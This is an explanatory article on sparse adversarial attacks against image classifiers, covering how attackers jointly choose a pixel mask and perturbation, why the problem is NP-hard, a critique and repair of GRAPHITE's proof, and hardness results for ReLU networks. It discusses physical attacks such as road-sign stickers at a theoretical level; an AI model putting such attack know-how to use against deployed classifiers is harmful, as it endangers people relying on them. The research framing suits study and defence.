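# Choosing an adversarial mask and perturbation together: why it is computationally hard, and the two-stage methods used instead

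## The mask, the perturbation and the problem of choosing both

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would still recognise it. Much of the research on images studies attacks that change every pixel by an amount too small to see. A sparse attack changes only a few pixels, but by any amount. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, mention broken pixels in an LED screen and stickers on a road sign as physical examples.

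A sparse attacker must choose which pixels to change and what values to give them, and each choice depends on the other. Suppose a model labels a handwritten 3 as an 8 only when two gaps on its left side are both dark. Darkening one gap doesn't change the label, so an attacker who tested the gaps one at a time would conclude that neither was worth changing. An attacker who tested both together but used the wrong shade of grey would reach the same conclusion.

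### Terms

An image x is a grid of pixels, each holding a number between 0 and 1, or three such numbers (channels) if the image is in colour. A classifier F computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Papers in this area often use two small test sets: MNIST, with handwritten digits of 28×28 = 784 pixels, and CIFAR-10, with colour photographs of 32×32 = 1,024 pixels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker picks the label beforehand. For example, making a classifier read a Stop sign as a 30 km/h speed limit is a targeted attack, and is usually harder than the untargeted attack of making it read the sign as anything but Stop.

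The mask M is a grid of zeros and ones with the same height and width as the image x. The attacker may change a pixel only where the mask is one. The perturbation δ holds the values to add. The attacked image is x + M·δ, where M and δ are multiplied pixel by pixel. For example, a pixel of brightness 0.2 with δ = 0.7 becomes 0.9 if its mask value is one and stays at 0.2 if it is zero.

The size of the mask is its number of ones, written ‖M‖₀ and called its ℓ0 norm. It is not a true norm, because doubling a vector doubles any true norm but leaves the number of non-zero entries unchanged. Unlike the more familiar ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, the ℓ0 norm does not measure how large a change is. For colour images, Zhong and Liu count a pixel as changed if any of its three channels changes. Other work counts each channel separately, and *Sparse-RS* (2020) warns that results under the two rules are not directly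 comparable.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. NIST defines white-box access as full knowledge of the system. The methods discussed here use that knowledge to compute gradients, which measure how the scores would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. With hard-label access, which NIST lists under "decision-based" attacks, the attacker can submit images but receives only the top label for each.

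The last term comes from physical attacks. A sticker that works in one photograph may fail from another angle or in weaker light, so researchers test an attack under many simulated conditions and average the results. Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020), in *GRAPHITE*, call this average transform-robustness: the share of sampled transformations under which the model still outputs the label the attacker wants. Each transformation combines a rotation of up to 50 degrees to either side, a small cropping error, a change of brightness and some blur. They usually draw 100 transformations, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points when the true value is 80%. That error is larger than the one- or two-point differences a method may use to decide whether to keep a few pixels.

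### The joint objective and its budgeted form

GRAPHITE is a framework for generating physical attacks on image classifiers, and its starting point is a single formula for both choices:

minimise over δ and M:  λ·‖M‖₀ − E_{t∼T} [ F(t(x + M·δ)) = y_tar ]

The label y_tar is the attacker's target. T is the distribution of transformations and t is one transformation drawn from it, so t(x + M·δ) is the attacked image as a camera might capture it. The square bracket equals 1 if the model outputs the target label for that view and 0 otherwise, and E averages this over draws of t. The second term is therefore the transform-robustness, a number between 0 and 1. It has a minus sign because the attacker wants it to be large and the whole formula is being minimized.

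The remaining symbol, λ, is a positive number that sets the penalty for each pixel in the mask. For example, one candidate attack might use 100 pixels and have 80% transform-robustness, while another uses 300 pixels and has 95%. At λ = 0.001, the small mask scores 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.70 and the large one 0.3 − 0.95 = −0.65, so the small mask is better because its score is lower. At λ = 0.0005, the scores become −0.75 and −0.80, so the large mask is better. A higher λ favors smaller masks, even if they are less reliable.

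Feng and colleagues set λ to 5 in their traffic-sign experiments, which fits badly with the formula as printed. If ‖M‖₀ is a plain count, each pixel adds a penalty of 5 while the success term can never exceed 1, so the best mask is empty. The setting makes sense if mask size is measured as a fraction of the image, which would give a 4×4 block of a 32×32 image a penalty of about 0.08. It would also be workable if the separate rule that transform-robustness must stay above 65% mostly determines the mask. A λ from one paper is therefore of little use in another unless both measure mask size in the same units.

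The budgeted form avoids the question of units by fixing the number of pixels in advance:

maximise over δ and M:  E_{t∼T} [ F(t(x + M·δ)) = y_tar ]  subject to  ‖M‖₀ ≤ k

Here k is the mask budget. Raising it never hurts the attacker, since every mask allowed at k = 10 is still allowed at k = 11. When Feng and colleagues raised a cap on mask size from 2% to 20% of the image, transform-robustness rose too. Zhong and Liu also use a budget, but they leave out the transformations and replace success with the model's loss (a smooth measure of how wrong its scores are), because a yes-or-no success has no gradient. A third version, used in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), is to find the fewest pixels with which the attack succeeds.

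The λ form and the k form are closely related but not interchangeable. Any exact solution for some λ is also the best attack for a budget equal to its own size, because a better attack with no more pixels would have had a lower score. But the best attack for a given budget may not be the solution for any λ. Suppose the best attack reaches 10% success with 10 pixels, 20% with 20 and 90% with 30. The 20-pixel attack is the solution for k = 20, but it is not the solution for any λ, because any λ low enough to favor 20 pixels over 10 also favors 30 over 20. Someone who wants to know what an attacker can do with exactly 20 pixels therefore needs the budgeted form.

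### Why neither enumeration nor gradient descent works

Trying every mask would take too long. A 32×32 image has about 3.3×10²³ masks of 10 pixels, and checking a billion per second would take some ten million years, even without finding the best perturbation for each mask. Ten pixels is also small compared with the masks in GRAPHITE's hard-label attacks on traffic signs, which used 170 pixels of a 32×32 grid on average. There are around 10¹⁹⁸ masks of that size. Even for the smaller MNIST images, Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, put the practical limit of checking every set at two pixels. They count 1.6×10¹⁰ sets of four pixels, 2.4×10¹² of five and 3.2×10¹⁴ of six, so each extra pixel multiplies the work by more than a hundred.

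A problem can have a huge number of candidates and still be easy. If the margin between two labels were a plain weighted sum of the pixel values, the attacker could work out how far each pixel alone can push the margin, sort the pixels by that amount and take the top k. This would give the exact answer without enumerating the candidates. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this shortcut on linear approximations of a network. The shortcut fails on the network itself because the effect of changing one pixel depends on what happens to the others, as with the two gaps in the handwritten 3.

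Gradient descent, the standard tool for finding adversarial perturbations, has a different problem. It improves a solution in many small steps and needs a slope to follow at each one, but a mask entry can only be zero or one, so it can't change by a small amount. Dropping the mask and counting the non-zero entries of the perturbation directly doesn't help. If the change to a pixel shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3, the count stays the same, so the slope is zero. When the change reaches zero, the count suddenly drops by one, and the slope at that point is undefined.

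An attacker with white-box access can still compute the gradient of the loss and enforce the budget after each step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a step that raises the loss, then moves the result to the nearest allowed perturbation. Under an ℓ0 budget, this means keeping roughly the k largest changes and erasing the rest. Zhong and Liu report that this version of PGD tends to get stuck in local maxima, where no small step improves the solution although better ones exist elsewhere. They attribute this to the budget being non-convex, which means that the average of two allowed perturbations may not be allowed. For example, if the budget is 10 pixels, averaging two perturbations that each change 10 pixels, with none in common, gives one that changes 20. *SegPAR* (2026), a paper on sparse attacks, still names the same two obstacles, non-convexity and the missing gradient.

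With hard-label access the attacker does not even have the gradient of the loss. Feng and colleagues point out that changing a single pixel is unlikely to change the label, so an attacker who tests pixels one at a time gets the same result nearly every time and cannot use the results to rank them. Averaging over transformations helps somewhat, because it replaces the single label with a success rate, which can take intermediate values. They still expect that one pixel will not change the rate, so they test blocks of pixels.

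All these difficulties concern the mask. Once M is fixed, the attacker only has to search over continuous values between known limits, which ordinary attack methods handle tolerably well. *AutoAdversary* (2022) calls the choice of pixels the main difficulty of sparse attacks. Two-stage methods are appealing because they fix a mask first and can then use ordinary methods to optimise the perturbation inside it.

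### What "hard" means

These two plans fail, but a cleverer one might work. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much computation they require, lets us ask precisely whether such a plan exists.

Complexity theory deals mostly with decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions. For the joint problem, the question might be whether there is a mask of at most k pixels, and a perturbation inside it, for which the model outputs the target label. Restricting the answer to yes or no loses little, because anyone who could answer this question quickly for every k could also find the size of the smallest successful mask by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes, which takes about ten questions for 1,024 pixels.

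The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains those for which a proposed solution can be checked within such a number of steps. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* page gives an example in which a university has 400 applicants for 100 dormitory places and a list of pairs who must not both get in. Given a proposed hundred, an official can check all 4,950 pairs against the list in an afternoon. Finding such a hundred seems to require something close to trying every possible group, and there are more ways to choose 100 students from 400 than there are atoms in the known universe. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

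A reduction is a quick translation of one problem into another, such that the answer to the second settles the first. Suppose a program can check whether a group contains 100 people who all know one another. If we enter the 400 students and record each compatible pair as acquaintances, the program's answer settles whether the dormitory can be filled without a clash. The acquaintance problem must then be at least as hard as the dormitory problem, because a fast method for the first would also give a fast method for the second. To show that a new problem is hard, we therefore translate a known hard problem into it. Translating the new problem into a hard one doesn't show this, because easy problems can also be translated into hard ones.

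A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. *SparseFool* (2018), an early sparse attack, justifies its approximations by noting that minimising the number of changed pixels leads to NP-hard problems. Feng and colleagues prove that an abstract version of mask selection is NP-complete. If P and NP differ, these worst-case results rule out a method that is fast and correct on every instance, but many individual images could still be easy.

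### Why a failed search proves little

Someone measuring a model's robustness can conclude from a successful 12-pixel attack that the smallest successful mask has at most 12 pixels, but can conclude very little from a failed search at that size, because a mask the search never tried might work. NIST describes a history of defences that seemed sound against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, and cites one study that broke 13 of them.

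The alternative is to prove that no attack exists within the budget. Programs called verifiers attempt such proofs, and they avoid checking every pixel set separately by handling many at once. If no change to a certain 50 pixels can alter the label, then no change to any 5 of them can either, so one proof covers about 2.1 million sets. FocusBranch, a verifier by Deng and colleagues, builds on this idea. Before testing it on MNIST and the similar Fashion-MNIST, they ran a strong attack algorithm and excluded every image for which it found an attack within the budget. At 5 pixels, 740 cases remained, each pairing one image with one network. FocusBranch proved 641 of them safe. It produced no proof for the other 99 within half an hour each, so the only evidence that those were safe was the failed attack search. At 6 pixels, the share proved safe ranged from 89% on the most favourable network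 to under 9% on the least favourable. The networks had at most a few thousand neurons, and the images had 784 pixels.

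## The proof that selecting a mask is NP-complete

In an appendix to the GRAPHITE paper, Feng and colleagues study mask selection without the image, the network or the perturbation, assuming only that every mask has a score. They argue that finding a small mask with a high score is NP-complete. The result holds when the score can be computed quickly, but their proof has a gap, and closing it requires a different reduction.

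### The problem in the appendix

The appendix replaces the image with a grid of n×n squares, in which two squares are neighbours if they share a side. A mask is a connected region of the grid, which means we can get from any of its squares to any other by moving between neighbours inside the region. This is stricter than the general definition of a mask, which allows scattered pixels.

A scoring function μ assigns a number μ(M) to each mask M. Feng and colleagues require μ to be monotone, which means that adding squares to a mask never lowers its score. This is a natural requirement for attacks, because an attacker with a larger mask can always leave the extra pixels as they were. The problem, which they call MASK_P(n, μ, r, t), is:

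given an n×n grid, a monotone scoring function μ, a size r and a threshold t, is there a connected mask M of at most r squares with μ(M) ≥ t?

Let μ(M) be the highest transform-robustness that any perturbation inside the mask M can reach. Because μ already accounts for the choice of perturbation, only the mask is left to choose. For example, with n = 32, r = 100 and t = 0.8, the question is whether some connected region of at most 100 pixels is enough for an attack that works in 80% of views.

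### How many connected masks there are

Requiring the mask to be connected rules out most candidates but still leaves too many to try. *Number of nonzero n X n binary arrays with all 1's connected* (Radcliffe, 2001) lists exact counts for small grids: 218 connected masks in a 3×3 grid, 2,301,877 in a 5×5 grid and about 2.8×10²⁶ in a 10×10 grid. About 7% of all masks in a 5×5 grid are connected, compared with about 0.02% in a 10×10 grid.

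Feng and colleagues give a simple argument that the number grows exponentially. Take a k×k block of the grid, with k odd, number its columns from 1 and fill every odd column. Each even column then lies between two full ones. A single square in it joins them, and any further squares in it touch them too. We can therefore choose any squares in an even column as long as we choose at least one, which gives 2^k − 1 options per column. There are (k − 1)/2 even columns, so the number of connected masks is at least

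(2^k − 1)^((k−1)/2).

For k = 5, the formula gives 31² = 961, far below the true count. But it grows quickly with k, and for k = 31, which fits inside a 32×32 image, it gives about 10¹⁴⁰.

The paper gives a larger bound, 2^(k(k+1)/2), which is 32,768 for k = 5, but its argument doesn't produce that many masks. The exponent makes sense if we number the columns from 0, as the paper does with its grid coordinates, because a 5×5 block then has three even columns containing 15 squares. But 2¹⁵ counts every way of filling those squares, including ways that leave the middle column empty and split the mask in two. If each even column must have at least one filled square, 31³ = 29,791 masks remain. Radcliffe's counts show that the paper's bound is still true for every grid from 2×2 to 13×13, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

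The paper also describes these masks as "of size k", although it defines size as the number of squares. For k = 5, every mask in the argument has at least 17 squares. *Number of n-ominoes in n X n grid*, in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), gives only 571 connected masks of exactly five squares in a 5×5 grid. So k must refer to the width of the block.

A large count alone doesn't make a problem hard, so Feng and colleagues also need a reduction from a known hard problem.

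### Set cover

The proof uses the set cover problem. Suppose a library wants access to 50 journals, and publishers sell them only in fixed bundles that partly overlap. The library needs to know whether it can get all 50 by buying at most k bundles. In general, given a universe U of elements (the journals) and a family of sets S₁, S₂, … (the bundles), set cover is the problem of deciding whether k or fewer of the sets together contain every element of U.

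A small instance will serve for the rest of the proof:

U = {1, 2, 3, 4},  S₁ = {1, 2},  S₂ = {3, 4},  S₃ = {1, 3},  S₄ = {2},  S₅ = {4},  k = 2.

The answer is yes, because S₁ and S₂ together contain all four elements. None of the other nine pairs does. With k = 1 the answer would be no, since no single set contains all four.

Richard Karp showed in 1972 that set cover is NP-complete, as MathWorld's *Set Cover Problem* notes. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty. A greedy method, which repeatedly picks the set that contains the most uncovered elements, always finds a cover at most about ln |U| + 1 times as large as the smallest one, where |U| is the number of elements. In the example, S₁, S₂ and S₃ tie for the first pick, and if the greedy method starts with S₃, it ends up with three sets instead of two. For 1,000 elements, the guarantee allows a cover nearly eight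 times as large as the smallest. *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) proves that guaranteeing a factor of (1 − ε) ln |U| is NP-hard for every fixed ε above zero, so no fast method can do much better in general unless P = NP.

### The printed reduction

The proof translates any set cover instance into a mask problem with the same answer. Feng and colleagues first let n be the larger of the number of elements and the number of sets, then draw an n×n grid. In the example, n = 5.

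Each square in the top row, row 0, stands for one set, so a mask that contains square 3 of row 0 selects S₃. The other rows are there only so that a mask can join squares of row 0 that aren't next to each other.

Next comes the score. For a mask M, let I be the list of positions it occupies in row 0. Then μ(M) = 1 if

I has at most k members, and the sets S_i with i in I together contain all of U,

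and μ(M) = 0 otherwise. The notation in the paper has a few misprints here, including a family of sets defined in terms of itself, but the meaning is clear.

Finally, they set the threshold t to 1 and the size r to n², and claim that the mask problem has a solution exactly when the set cover instance does. The paper calls this easy to see. If at most k sets cover U, joining their squares in row 0 through row 1 gives a mask that scores 1. Conversely, any mask that scores 1 corresponds to at most k sets that cover U, by the definition of the score. A fast method for the mask problem would therefore give a fast method for set cover.

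### Where the proof breaks

The translation preserves the answer, but its output isn't an instance of the mask problem, because the problem's definition requires μ to be monotone and this μ is not. In the example, a mask that contains squares 1 and 2 of row 0 scores 1. Adding square 3 selects a third set, which exceeds the limit of k = 2, so the score falls to 0.

Deleting the condition that I has at most k members would make the score monotone, but the reduction would then fail for another reason. The size limit r = n² is the whole grid, so the full mask is always allowed, and no mask can beat it under a monotone score. A single test of the full mask would therefore settle the question, even though a 5×5 grid has more than two million connected masks. The answer would also be wrong for set cover. In the example, the full mask selects all five sets, which cover U, so the answer would be yes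 for k = 1 as well as for k = 2.

All the difficulty in the printed version thus comes from the one condition that breaks monotonicity. The argument shows that the problem is NP-hard if the score may fall as the mask grows, but it doesn't prove the theorem, which claims NP-hardness for monotone scores. Feng and colleagues kept the same proof in a later version of the paper.

### A repair

We can close the gap by moving the limit k out of the score and into the size r. The following argument does not come from the GRAPHITE paper or any other publication, so readers should check it.

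Setting r = k won't work, because a mask must be connected, and connecting the selected squares can require extra ones. Selecting S₁ and S₂ takes two squares, since they are neighbours, but selecting S₁ and S₅, at opposite ends of the row, takes at least five. The number of squares needed would then depend on where the selected sets are in the row. The proof therefore requires every mask to contain all of row 1, so that every mask uses the same number of squares to stay connected.

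Keep the n×n grid, with the squares of row 0 standing for the sets as before. If there are fewer than n sets, the leftover squares in row 0 stand for nothing. Assume n is at least 2, since an instance with one element and one set needs no reduction. Let μ(M) = 1 if

M contains all n squares of row 1, and the sets selected by its squares in row 0 together contain all of U,

and μ(M) = 0 otherwise. Set r = n + k and t = 1.

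This score is monotone, meaning that adding squares to a mask never lowers it. A score of 0 is already the minimum, so we only need to check masks that score 1. If M scores 1 and we add squares to it, the larger mask still contains all of row 1 and still selects every set that M selected. Those sets cover U, so the score stays at 1.

Now suppose that k or fewer sets cover U. Build a mask from all of row 1 and the squares in row 0 that stand for those sets. This mask has at most n + k squares and scores 1. It is also connected, because row 1 is an unbroken line and each chosen square in row 0 is directly above a square of row 1. The mask problem therefore has a solution.

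Conversely, suppose that a connected mask of at most n + k squares scores 1. It must contain the n squares of row 1, so at most k of its squares are in row 0. The sets corresponding to those k or fewer squares cover U, because otherwise the mask would score 0. They are therefore a solution to the set cover instance.

Writing down the grid, the list of sets and the rule for μ takes little time, so a fast method for the mask problem would again give a fast method for set cover. This makes the problem NP-hard. It is also in NP if μ is quick to compute, because a computer can then check a proposed mask quickly. It counts the mask's squares, searches outward from one of them to check that they are connected, computes the score and compares it with t. For the μ above, computing the score means going along row 1 and ticking off the elements of the selected sets, which takes on the order of n² steps.

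In the example, n = 5 and k = 2, so r = 7. Each of the four masks in the table contains all of row 1 and the listed squares of row 0.

| Squares in row 0 | Elements covered | Size of mask | Repaired μ | Printed μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Only the mask with squares 1 and 2 scores 1 within the budget of seven. No other mask in the grid does, because row 1 uses five squares and S₁ and S₂ are the only pair that covers U. With k = 1 the budget would be six, and no mask would succeed. The last two masks score 1 under the repaired rule but are too large. Under the printed rule they score 0, although the mask in the bottom row contains the successful one in the top row.

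A search that only removes squares could stop at the mask with squares 3, 4 and 5 and miss the seven-square mask, because removing any one of the first mask's eight squares drops the score to 0.

The problem remains hard even if the mask need not be connected. Allowing scattered squares simplifies the reduction, because we can drop the condition about row 1 and set r = k. This version also fits GRAPHITE better, since its algorithm builds a mask from small square patches that may lie apart. The smallest successful mask then has exactly as many squares as the smallest cover has sets, so the result on approximation carries over. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a scattered mask within (1 − ε) ln |U| times the smallest possible size. The reduction for connected masks doesn't establish this limit, because the n squares of row 1 outnumber the k squares that represent the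 cover. Filling rows 0 and 1 completely takes 2n squares, which is less than twice the budget of n + k.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem depends on how the solver receives μ. If μ were given as a table listing the score of every mask, the input would be exponentially long. The problem would then be easy, because a solver could read the whole table in time polynomial in the input's length. The theorem therefore needs a μ with a short description, such as a formula or a program. Membership in NP also requires μ to be quick to compute, so that a proposed mask can be checked in polynomial time. Feng and colleagues allow any monotone function and say only that checking is easy.

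An attacker with hard-label access has no description of μ and can only test masks one by one. A simple argument, also not from the paper, gives a limit for this setting that holds even if P = NP. Suppose that every mask of more than r squares scores 1, and every other mask scores 0, except perhaps a single mask of exactly r squares. This score is monotone, and the attacker learns nothing about the other masks of r squares by testing one of them. To be sure that no mask within the budget succeeds, the attacker has to test every connected mask of r squares. OEIS gives about 2.2×10¹¹ of these for r = 18 in an 18×18 grid. A real classifier is unlikely to behave this way, so a practical method has to rely on patterns in its outputs that the theorem doesn't assume.

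Applying the theorem to an actual attack requires choosing μ, and the obvious choices fit imperfectly. One is the success of the best perturbation inside the mask. This is monotone, but computing it requires finding that perturbation, which can itself be hard when the model is a neural network. Checking a proposed solution doesn't require this search if the perturbation is submitted along with the mask. A computer then only has to run the model on the attacked image once for each transformation in a fixed sample.

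GRAPHITE's hard-label attack uses a fixed fill while it compares masks, copying the pixels of an image of the target class into each mask. It scores a mask by the transform-robustness of the result, which takes one query per transformation. This score need not be monotone. Suppose the model outputs the target label when some margin is above zero, and the margin starts at −1. Copying pixel a adds 2, while copying pixel b subtracts 1.5, because some pixels in an image of the target class can lower the margin. A mask with only a gives a margin of 1 and succeeds, whereas a mask with both gives −0.5 and fails. An attacker free to choose the perturbation would leave b unchanged, but the fixed fill doesn't allow that. The repaired theorem therefore doesn't cover this stage of GRAPHITE. The printed reduction does allow scores that fall, but it doesn't show whether a classifier with a fixed fill could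 produce the particular scores the reduction uses.

That last limitation applies to both versions of the proof. Each constructs μ from a set cover instance, so it shows only that some scoring functions are hard to search. Others are easy. If μ counted squares, for example, a suitable mask would exist whenever t was no larger than r and the grid was big enough. A trained classifier and a given image fix one particular μ, and the theorem doesn't establish how hard that μ is to search. In the main text, Feng and colleagues write that finding an optimal solution with a constrained mask size is NP-complete, directly after giving the joint objective for the mask and the perturbation. The appendix doesn't support so broad a claim, because it contains no classifier, transformations or perturbation. Extending the result to neural networks would require showing that networks can produce the scoring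 functions that are hard to search.

Even then, the result would concern the worst case. Karp (2010), in *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, an introduction to a reprint of his 1972 paper, observes that simple heuristics often find near-optimal solutions to NP-hard problems. In the mid-1970s he tried to explain this by studying their performance on randomly drawn instances. The work succeeded mathematically but had limited influence because nobody could show that the random instances resembled those found in practice. He writes that the success of many heuristics "remains a mystery".

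## What is known about hardness for real neural networks

The theorem on mask selection doesn't involve a neural network, so hardness for networks has to be proved separately. An attacker has to choose both which pixels to change and what values to give them. Choosing the values is hard for some networks, even when every pixel can be changed, while for others the best values are obvious and only choosing the pixels is hard.

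### Finding the values when every pixel is allowed

Most of the proofs concern networks of ReLUs, or rectified linear units. A ReLU is a neuron that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the mask budget covers the whole image and there are no transformations, the attacker has no mask to choose, and the joint problem is to decide whether the network gives the target label to at least one image. This is a case of ReLU verification, the problem of deciding whether at least one permitted input leads to a specified output.

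Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that ReLU verification is NP-complete, as Weng, Zhang and colleagues note in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018). Sälzer and Lange reworked the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and found that the problem stays hard for networks with just one layer. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), adds a polynomial bound missing from an earlier argument and proves hardness for networks that contain only ReLUs.

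*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows where the difficulty comes from by encoding 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, as a ReLU network. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all m clauses, each of which offers three conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each variable becomes a pixel, with white (1) for true and black (0) for false. Each clause gets four ReLUs. Three of them each add 1/3 to the network's output if their condition holds, and the fourth subtracts 1/3 for each condition beyond the first that holds. A clause therefore contributes 1/3 if at least one of its conditions holds and 0 if none does.

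Soltanalian proves that rounding every pixel to black or white never lowers the output, so grey pixels don't help the attacker. The output can therefore reach m/3 only if some assignment satisfies all m clauses. If the classifier gives the target label whenever the output exceeds m/3 − 1/6, a fast method for deciding whether any image gets that label would also solve 3SAT.

Finding the perturbation values can be hard even when there is only one pixel and so no mask to choose. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer, provided there can be many layers. The proof stores a whole true/false assignment in the base-4 digits of that input, writing 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, true, false, true becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 29/64.

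However, this result depends on unlimited precision. A grey pixel in an ordinary digital image has 256 levels, enough for four base-4 digits, so an attacker could try all 256. Soltanalian's network needs only black and white pixels, so limited precision doesn't make it easier to attack.

### Why choosing the mask as well keeps the problem in NP

A problem is in NP if we can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in polynomial time. In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2024) uses a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off as the proposed solution. The list replaces the attacked image, whose pixel values are real numbers that might take a huge number of digits to write down. An "on" ReLU outputs its weighted sum and an "off" one outputs 0, so the list turns the whole network into a linear function. We can then check the list by using a linear program to find an input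 that fits it, which takes polynomial time.

Wurm considers attacks that stay close to the original input under the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. The argument extends to the joint problem if we add the mask to the proposal. The linear program then has these constraints:

- pixels outside the mask keep their original values, and pixels inside it lie between 0 and 1;
- each "on" ReLU has a weighted sum of at least 0, and each "off" ReLU a sum of at most 0;
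- the target's score exceeds every other score.

For example, let u and v be the darkness of the two gaps in the handwritten 3, both starting at 0. Suppose the network has a single ReLU, h = ReLU(2u + 2v − 3), and outputs 8 when h exceeds 1/2. If the proposal contains both gaps and marks the ReLU as on, the program requires 2u + 2v − 3 > 1/2, which u = v = 1 satisfies. If the mask contains only the first gap, v stays at 0 and 2u − 3 is negative for every allowed u, so the ReLU is always off and the label stays 3.

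A network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N possible lists of which ReLUs are on and which are off. For the problem to be in NP, it is enough that one correct list can be checked quickly. But proving that no attack exists requires ruling out every list for every mask within the budget.

The same approach works for transform-robustness on a fixed sample of views if each transformation is piecewise linear in the pixel values, as blurring is. The proposal specifies the views in which the attack succeeds and includes a separate on/off list for each. The approach doesn't work for every kind of network because, as Wurm points out, with some smooth activation functions a computer may be unable to determine exactly which of two scores is larger.

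The joint problem stays in NP because the attacker chooses both the mask and the values, so one proposed solution can contain both. The problem would be harder if an opponent chose the values. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study one such problem, finding the smallest set of input features that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. For multilayer ReLU networks with binary inputs, they prove this problem complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most complexity theorists believe is larger than NP.

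### Linear classifiers and two ways to score a mask

For a linear classifier with two classes, the mask and the perturbation are both easy to choose. The margin is the target's score minus the other score, and it equals w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel. If wᵢ is positive, the attacker gains most by raising pixel i to 1, which adds wᵢ(1 − xᵢ) to the margin. If wᵢ is negative, the attacker gains most by lowering the pixel to 0, which adds |wᵢ|xᵢ. We call this largest gain gᵢ.

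Because the pixels don't interact, the best total gain from a mask is the sum of its gᵢ, so the best mask of k pixels is the k pixels with the largest gᵢ. To find the smallest successful mask, we add pixels in decreasing order of gᵢ until the margin is above zero. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) extends the rule to colour images, where a pixel's gain is the sum over its channels.

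The table shows four pixels of an image whose margin starts at −3. The last two columns use a fixed fill, such as pixels from an image of the target class.

| Pixel | Value | Weight | Largest gain | Fill value | Gain with fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −2 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

With the best perturbation, pixels 2 and 3 together gain 3.3 and the attack succeeds. Pixel 3 has the largest weight but the second-largest gain, because it starts halfway between black and white. With the fill, pixels 2 and 3 together gain only 2.8, so the attacker also needs pixel 1, which raises the margin to 0.5. Adding pixel 4 lowers the margin to 0.3, because the fill moves that pixel in the wrong direction.

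As in the earlier two-pixel example, adding pixels to a mask can lower its score under a fixed fill but not under the best perturbation. A mask that succeeds with the fill also succeeds with the best perturbation, so the smallest mask that succeeds with the fill is at least as large as the smallest successful mask. In the table, it is one pixel larger.

Sorting by the relevant gain gives the best mask for a linear classifier under either score. For a ReLU network, computing the best-perturbation score exactly can be as hard as verification.

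### Choosing the pixels when the values are easy

Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse Approximate Solutions to Linear Systems*, proved that it is NP-hard to find a vector z with as few non-zero entries as possible such that Az is within a given error of b. The hard part is choosing which entries may be non-zero, because once they are chosen, least squares finds their values quickly.

The proof starts from another covering problem, in which we are given 3q elements and a collection of three-element sets and must decide whether q of the sets contain every element exactly once. We make each set a column of A, with ones at its three elements and zeros elsewhere, and let b be all ones. If an element is in none of the chosen columns, its entry of Az is 0 and the error is at least 1. So if the allowed error is below 1, the chosen columns must cover all 3q elements, and q columns can do this only if none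 of them overlap.

Sorting fails here because a single choice of columns has to satisfy many equations at once. A targeted attack on a linear classifier with many classes faces the same difficulty, since the target has to beat every other class. A reduction from set cover, which is not Natarajan's construction, shows this. Each set becomes a pixel that starts at 0, and each element becomes a rival class. The target's score is fixed at 0, and each rival's score is 1/2 minus the sum of the pixels whose sets contain it. The target wins only if, for every rival, the attacker changes at least one pixel whose set contains that rival, and setting those pixels to 1 is then enough. The smallest successful mask therefore has as many pixels as the smallest cover has sets.

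The construction shows little about hardness on MNIST, because ten classes allow only nine elements. An untargeted attack also avoids the problem, since it succeeds as soon as any one rival class scores higher than the original label. The attacker can sort the pixels once for each rival class and keep the smallest mask.

Two classes are enough to make the problem hard when the network has a hidden layer. Barceló and colleagues study "minimum change required", the problem of deciding whether switching at most k of a model's binary inputs can change its output. They show that sorting solves it in polynomial time for perceptrons, which are linear classifiers with two classes, but that it is NP-complete for multilayer ReLU networks.

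The proof uses vertex cover, the problem of choosing at most k points of a graph so that every edge has at least one chosen endpoint. It constructs a network that outputs 1 exactly when its "on" inputs form such a cover. Starting from an input of all zeros, the smallest number of inputs that must be switched on to change the output is the size of the smallest vertex cover.

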